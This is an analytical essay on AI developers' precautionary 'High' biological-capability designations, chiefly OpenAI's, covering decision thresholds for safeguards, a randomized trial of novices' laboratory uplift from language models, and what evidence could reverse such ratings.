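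California's legislature moved in this direction while it worked on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Clymer and colleagues quote an early version that called for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". A later version, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, would have required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm and to take "reasonable care" to apply appropriate safeguards.

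### Should restrictions require positive evidence of danger?

Under European law, consumers usually have to prove that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidance. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose producers must prove that they are safe. Authorities can ask other producers to do the same, but only case by case. Someone who wants the usual rule to apply to AI can argue that a model is a general tool, closer to a search engine or a library than to a pesticide, and that most of its users mean no harm.

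The burden of unnecessary safeguards falls mainly on people with legitimate biology questions. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask detailed biology questions is planning an attack, and that a monitor flags 84 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. The monitor would flag about 1,200 innocent people for every attacker it flagged. Some of them may be working on vaccines or other defenses against the diseases that the safeguards cover. If the model gives them a vague answer, they may not realize that it could have given a better one.

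If such losses raise *C* from 1 to 10 while *L* stays at 50, the threshold for precaution rises from 2 to 17 percent. A developer that counts only its own expenses will therefore apply safeguards too readily.

The evidence about *C* is mostly indirect. OpenAI's monitors for biology and cybersecurity raised many false alarms on difficult test examples, but this doesn't show how many researchers lost access or what work they had to delay. Without that data, any estimate of *C* is a guess, and those who most want to limit precaution have the strongest reason to collect it.

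Special access for vetted users, which OpenAI planned and Anthropic allowed, can reduce the loss from restrictions. If it cuts *C* from 10 to 3, the threshold falls from 17 to about 6 percent. Such access helps established laboratories more than students, or scientists in countries where a company cannot easily check their credentials.

A demand for positive evidence is much less plausible if it means waiting for proof, because in biology the first conclusive evidence might be an attack. The court in the Pfizer case rejected this kind of delay, reasoning that a principle meant to prevent harm would be pointless if authorities had to wait for the harm to occur. The court did require sufficient indications of a risk, which can also count as positive evidence. By that standard, a developer needs some evidence about the particular model before it restricts users, and must then either rule out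 the danger or apply the safeguards. Both sides could accept this division of the burden, though they would still disagree about how much evidence should start the process.

### Does it matter what the model is called?

A third view is that the argument over the rating is a distraction, because the public's protection depends on whether the safeguards work, not on whether the model is rated High. Teran praised OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent but wrote that "the real test" would be how the protections performed in practice.

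Safeguards will probably become more important. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will mostly rely on models' inability to cause harm, but that models will eventually cross the capability thresholds if they keep advancing. Developers will then have to argue that nobody can use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. A precautionary designation requires that argument early, while the model may still be too weak to cause such harm. If a safeguard fails during that time, the model's limitations may still prevent a catastrophe.

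The decision rule supports this view up to a point, because *L* counts only the harm that safeguards prevent. Suppose a High model without safeguards would cause an expected loss of 50 and *C* is 1. If we ignore the small cost of safeguards when they are needed, the threshold is about 2 percent for safeguards that prevent nine-tenths of the loss and about 17 percent for those that prevent only a tenth. Unreliable safeguards thus weaken the case for a designation as well as the protection it gives. A developer that cannot make them work should consider withholding the model, which would prevent more of the loss but also cost more.

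But the rating has practical consequences. Because OpenAI rated o3 below High, it did not have to show in a Safeguards Report that the model's protections were sufficient. The rating matters even more for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, where a rating below High may be the only argument for release. The claim that the name doesn't matter is therefore most convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers and has safeguards that outsiders have already tested.

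### Is a High label cheap?

When a company chooses its own label, people have reason to suspect that a High designation is closer to advertising than to a safety measure. Once the company has built the safeguards, calling the next model High adds little burden. The company may earn praise for being responsible, and the label also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful.

Two decisions OpenAI made in the same week of August 2025 fit this suspicion. It applied the label to GPT-5 thinking, where doing so was easy, but not to gpt-oss, where the label would probably have prevented the release. Gpt-oss also had lower test scores, however, so this difference does not show that convenience determined either decision.

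Other decisions are hard to explain as publicity. Anthropic added extensive security controls for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI paused some of its own research because of its doubt about Astra. Publicity would hardly have required either step. If OpenAI had wanted to advertise ChatGPT agent's power, it would have had little reason to stress that it had no definitive evidence of High capability.

Under the decision rule, the less burdensome a precaution is (the lower *C*), the less likely a danger has to be before a developer should guard against it. For example, a smoke alarm is worth installing partly because it costs so little.

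Outsiders learn less about a model from a High label that requires little evidence. Suppose a company would apply the label to 95 percent of models that really are High and to 90 percent of those that are not. If a reader starts with a 20 percent chance that a new model is High, learning that it has the label raises the chance only to 21 percent. Such a label does not prove to customers that the model is powerful, and it is little evidence that the company is unusually careful. To judge the company's care, customers would have to look at the test results and at how well the safeguards resist attack.

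The label can still cause problems for the company later, because it gives critics a public promise to hold the company to, as the Midas Project did after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

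## What evidence could reverse the designation

A precautionary designation can end when the developer finds that the model is above the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, or when the developer withdraws the designation, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In biology, OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High in August 2026, thirteen months after it first took the precaution with ChatGPT agent.

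### How the biology rating passed from model to model

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) said that OpenAI was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5 at launch. The addendum gave no new reason. It also replaced the word "capability" with "risk", although safeguards can lower the risk from a model without changing what the model can do.

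OpenAI reported no new biological tests for GPT-5.1, although a low result might have removed the High rating in biology. It did test near-final versions in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where a High rating would have been new, and concluded that they had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in either area.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a precautionary High rating can continue without anyone gathering the evidence that might end it. OpenAI applies the framework to a release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report." Every major new model counts as such a release, but an incremental update counts only if its capability has risen unexpectedly. Once OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for High biological capability, it can update a model under the same safeguards without reassessing whether the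 model is High. This saves work and does not make the public less safe.

OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, still without definitive evidence. By July 2026 the rating also covered cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. OpenAI was "treating" all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A year earlier, the ChatGPT agent card had labeled OpenAI's small model o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology". In August 2026, OpenAI used the word "treating" again for updated versions of Sol and Luna.

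OpenAI writes more directly when it has a finding. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity. The card's opening overview gives no biology rating. If OpenAI had established by that summer that its models could help novices create biological threats, it would presumably have said so just as plainly. "Treating" probably still meant a precaution, though it may also have become a habit of wording.

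OpenAI has not published a condition for withdrawing the rating. Under version 2 of the framework, if OpenAI finds a model to be below High, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI comes closest to promising a review in the ChatGPT agent card, where it undertakes to revisit its threat model's assumptions "as conditions change." Its examples are growing hostility between states, unexpectedly capable public models, and changes in the number and regulation of contract laboratories. Tighter regulation of these laboratories might reduce the danger, but OpenAI did not say that it would then lower the rating.

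An outsider has to infer from the definition of High what evidence would be enough to reverse the designation. The definition concerns what novices can create with a model's help, so the most direct lawful test is to watch novices attempt similar work with harmless materials.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI made its first two precautionary designations that summer. The test is probably the randomized trial whose early results Google considered when it rated Gemini 3 Pro.

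The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus large language models (LLMs). Everyone first received four hours of training in using LLMs. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction apart from safety training.

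The participants attempted five tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core sequence. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people in each group would complete all three.

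The internet-only group comes close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition. The researchers blocked language models and AI search summaries on the participants' devices and the network, and only four of the 76 later reported occasionally using AI tools to study. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. This was particularly useful because the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might welcome a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

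| Result | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models did not help more people finish the core sequence. For cell culture, the difference among all participants could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.059). The difference was statistically significant among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). However, the researchers compared several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this result is only moderate evidence.

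Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an 85.5 percent chance that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the comparison they had planned. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. The models may therefore have helped people get further without helping more of them finish.

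### Why the result does not show that there was no uplift

With only nine successes in total, the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on the core sequence. The researchers, experts and experienced forecasters all greatly overestimated the novices. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group to succeed, while the experts and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent.

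If the models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12.4 percent. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect that effect only 36 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it would find no significant difference, as this trial did.

To reverse a designation, a developer needs to exclude a meaningful benefit, which takes a larger trial. Suppose that "meaningful" means at least doubling the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. If the model actually gives no help, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

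*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the success rate without the model, 0.066, and *d* is the increase to be excluded, also 0.066. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645, which limits the chance of wrongly excluding a real doubling to 5 percent. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842, which gives the trial an 80 percent chance of excluding the doubling if the model is useless. So

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.066² ≈ 175.

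A trial would therefore need about 350 people, more than twice as many as took part. Even this number is too low, because it treats a doubling as a fixed gain of 6.6 percentage points. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to rule out a doubling of the true internet-only rate, whatever it is, because they would have to estimate the ratio of two small percentages.

The calculation also assumes that the model gives no help at all. If the model instead multiplies success by 1.4, as the combined estimate suggests, novices using it would succeed 9.2 percent of the time. That is closer to 13.2 percent, so telling the two apart would take a larger trial, with about 570 people in each group even under the simpler formula.

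The published result is still evidence against a large benefit. The interval for the success rate in the group with language models runs from about 2 to 13 percent, well below the 27 percent that forecasters had predicted. The observed result, four successes with the models and five without, is about two and a half times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate.

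Suppose a reviewer sees a 20 percent chance that the models double novices' success and an 80 percent chance that they make no difference. The trial lowers the chance of doubling to about 9 percent. In the earlier example, where a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, a developer should keep the precaution until that chance falls to about 2 percent. Reaching 2 percent would take roughly three trials of this size with the same result.

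### What a larger copy of the trial would still miss

The trial did not include ChatGPT agent, and it included GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. At the start, participants could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Participants could switch between models whenever they liked, so the researchers could not attribute the result to any one of them.

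The companies' safety classifiers were off, which removed one obstacle an attacker would face. Turning them off does not make a model helpful-only, since it can still refuse because of its training. Refusals were probably a smaller problem here than in OpenAI's quizzes on abrin and anthrax, because the participants asked about ordinary laboratory work.

Many participants may have got less out of the models than a more practiced user would. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more were not more successful at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hands-on technique may be easier to learn by watching, in which case more training in writing prompts would have limited benefit.

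The researchers also supplied the laboratory and most of the materials. An attacker would have to find both, and ChatGPT agent's better searching might matter most there. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trial meant to clear a particular model would need a helpful-only version of it, novices with enough time to learn to use it, and harmless stand-ins for the stages this trial left out.

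A trial proving that novices gain nothing from ChatGPT agent would remove the basis for its High rating, but might not end the restrictions on users. While preparing the model's safeguards, OpenAI also found that it might directly help experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. That danger is outside the High definition, but OpenAI took steps against it before the launch, and it would remain a reason for safeguards.

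### Laboratory results and question-based tests

Most of the evidence behind the designations comes from written tests, and Epoch AI has doubted that high scores on them indicate much about real risk. The trial supports that doubt. Its organizers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, including some that had beaten experts, yet novices with access to these models completed the core sequence no more often than novices without access.

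Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. A novice may also not notice when an answer is wrong. In molecular cloning, for instance, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with language models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. If these explanations are correct, benchmark scores overstate what a model can do for a novice.

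The other explanation is that the models could have helped more if the participants had known how to use them better. In that case, the trial underestimated the danger, which would grow as people became better at using the models. The researchers think both explanations may be partly true, but they could not tell how much each contributed. A developer that wants to use the trial to withdraw a designation has to show that the models' own limits explain most of the gap.

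Earlier studies are of little help here. According to Hong and colleagues, the public studies with human participants, including one by the research organization RAND in 2024, mostly tested written planning and searching for information. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning was also of this kind. The few studies of hands-on laboratory work, including work reported by the UK AI Security Institute, had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. With ten people and a success rate near 6 percent, at most one person will probably succeed, whatever the model contributes.

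### Showing that something else holds novices back

A developer could also argue that some necessary step stops novices and that the model cannot help with it. OpenAI used this kind of argument for nuclear weapons. In version 2 of its framework, it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the list of dangers it tracks to a list for further research. It cited "significant physical barriers to success," such as the need for fissile material and specialized equipment, and noted that much of the necessary knowledge is classified. That secrecy also prevents OpenAI from fully studying the danger.

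A bottleneck limits how many novices can succeed, but it does not always limit how much a model helps. In the earlier example, a novice has an 80 percent chance of completing each of the information and planning steps and a 5 percent chance of completing the laboratory step, which gives a 3.2 percent chance of overall success. A model that guaranteed success at the first two steps but did not help in the laboratory would raise that chance to 5 percent, an increase of a little more than half.

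Now suppose that the chances of finding the information and of planning successfully are only 20 percent each. The novice's overall chance is then 0.2 percent, and the same model would again raise it to 5 percent, 25 times as high. The laboratory bottleneck is the same in both cases, so a developer who relies on it has to show either that a 5 percent success rate is acceptable or that novices already manage most of the other steps without the model.

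OpenAI's published analysis does not answer this question. Its threat model defines a "critical step" as one that an attacker must complete, that is common to several kinds of attacker, and that AI could play a central part in completing. This definition is sensible for deciding where to put safeguards, but it excludes the steps that AI cannot help with, and a bottleneck argument depends on those steps.

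Experts can also be wrong about where the bottleneck is. Before the trial, the researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from someone experienced, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Cloning and virus production were harder than they expected. Some of the models' errors in cloning may also be temporary. The researchers note that newer tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in analyzing sequences and designing procedures.

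A physical bottleneck might last longer than a gap in a model's knowledge, but it is not necessarily permanent. A novice who lacks laboratory skill might be able to hire a company to do the work. If such companies had to screen their customers and orders strictly, the bottleneck would be harder to get around, and the evidence for it would come from inspecting the companies rather than testing the model.

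### Changing the rule instead of the evidence

OpenAI could also withdraw a designation without new evidence about the model, for instance by setting a numerical threshold for "meaningful" assistance. Because the laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, the trial would rule out meaningful assistance for the models and tasks it covered if the threshold were a tripling of novices' success, but not if it were a doubling. Publishing a threshold would make the definition clearer, but one chosen after the results are known could be picked to produce the preferred answer.

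The date of the baseline matters just as much. If OpenAI used the tools of June 2025 instead of those of 2021, the comparison would include o3. GPT-5 thinking has about the same biology scores as o3, so it would offer a novice little extra help and would probably fall below High, even though its capabilities had not changed. OpenAI would then be measuring how much the model adds to existing dangers instead of how dangerous it is.

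Both are reasonable questions, and the framework deals with existing dangers in a clause on marginal risk. Suppose another developer releases a model with High capability and no comparable safeguards. Dangerous help is then available elsewhere, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm. In such a case OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires, provided that it meets these conditions:

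- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Under the clause, a model would still be High, or treated as High, but with weaker safeguards. In the decision rule, the other developer's release lowers *L*, the loss that OpenAI's safeguards can avert, but does not change *p*, the chance that OpenAI's model is above the threshold.

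OpenAI would find the requirement of rigorous confirmation hard to meet in biology. It would have to establish that another company's model has High capability, which it had not managed to do for its own models even with full access to them. Test scores similar to those of GPT-5 thinking would hardly be enough. OpenAI could use the clause more easily in cybersecurity, where it can test capabilities more directly.

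Changing the threshold can be justified, and Google gave a reason for changing its critical level before it rated Gemini 3 Pro. But a developer that changes its threshold and withdraws a designation at the same time should report how it would have rated the model under the old threshold. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is safer than the developer feared or the developer now accepts more of the risk.

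### Which evidence answers which reason

How far new evidence counts against a designation depends on why the developer made it.

| Reason for the precaution | A large trial excludes meaningful uplift | A bottleneck holds novices back |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains may have added up (ChatGPT agent) | Removes the reason for the tested model | Weakens the reason if the gains are in other steps and novices already manage those fairly well |
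| Readiness for later versions (GPT-5 thinking) | Removes the reason only if the model is far below the threshold | Removes the reason only if later versions cannot relieve the bottleneck |
| Danger not ruled out (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Answers the doubt if the trial meets the developer's standard of proof | Answers the doubt if novices have no practical way around the bottleneck |

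Of OpenAI's two designations, ChatGPT agent's would be easier to reverse with new evidence, because a large trial with o3 could test the claim that earlier models were already on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help. If o3 gave novices almost no help, a slightly better model would be unlikely to help them meaningfully, unless it removed a specific obstacle that had been holding them back. The published trial included o3, but it did not separate the effects of different models and was too small to rule out a doubling in novices' performance, so it weakens OpenAI's claim without refuting it.

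A trial could refute OpenAI's precautionary reason for designating GPT-5 thinking as High capability without affecting its other reason, readiness. Before such a result could reverse the designation, OpenAI would have to say whether readiness alone is enough to keep it. By GPT-5.2, the company no longer mentioned readiness. If its reasons really had changed, the designation would be easier to challenge with evidence.

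A developer that applies the designation because it cannot rule out the danger needs to rule it out to reverse the designation. The developer should also say how certain it must be, which Google did not do when it reversed Deep Think's rating. A published standard could be quite short. For example, a developer might promise to withdraw the designation if a trial with a helpful-only model shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the model less than doubles novices' success.

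### Why new models arrive before the results

Almost eight months passed between the first session of the laboratory trial and the publication of its results on 18 February 2026. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, a study of o3 could no longer settle the rating of any model OpenAI was about to launch.

A larger trial would take even longer. The researchers fitted 153 people into one laboratory by running morning and afternoon shifts. At that rate, 350 people would need three eight-week rounds, or about half a year of laboratory work, before anyone analyzed the results. The researchers would also have to choose between allowing new models in later rounds, which would mix results from different models, and getting a precise result about an old model.

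OpenAI anticipated this difficulty in version 2 of its framework. It explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less additional training, so it was releasing better models more often. It therefore relies on automated tests for each release and occasionally checks those tests against slower work, such as laboratory studies.

The delay makes it harder to withdraw a designation than to confirm one. If a trial shows that a model gives novices substantial help, the finding stays useful through several releases, because more capable successors very probably help them too. But a finding of no help can be out of date by the time it appears, because a newer model might give that help.

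Automated tests could allow a reassuring trial result to be applied to newer models. If a large trial showed that novices gain nothing meaningful from one model, a developer could argue that a new model with the same or lower test scores is also below High, much as OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3. If the trial had tested o3, this argument would work for GPT-5 thinking but probably not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored clearly higher than o3 on SecureBio's virology test. The argument would also depend on the tests measuring what novices need, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that they do.

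Researchers could also run a continuous trial, with a permanent internet-only group and a new group for each major model. They would not have to design and staff a new study every time, and their estimate of the internet-only success rate would become more precise. Testing each model would still require enough new novices and several weeks of laboratory work. In the meantime, a developer could release the model under precautionary safeguards, then review the designation when the results came in, as trade law requires for provisional restrictions on food.
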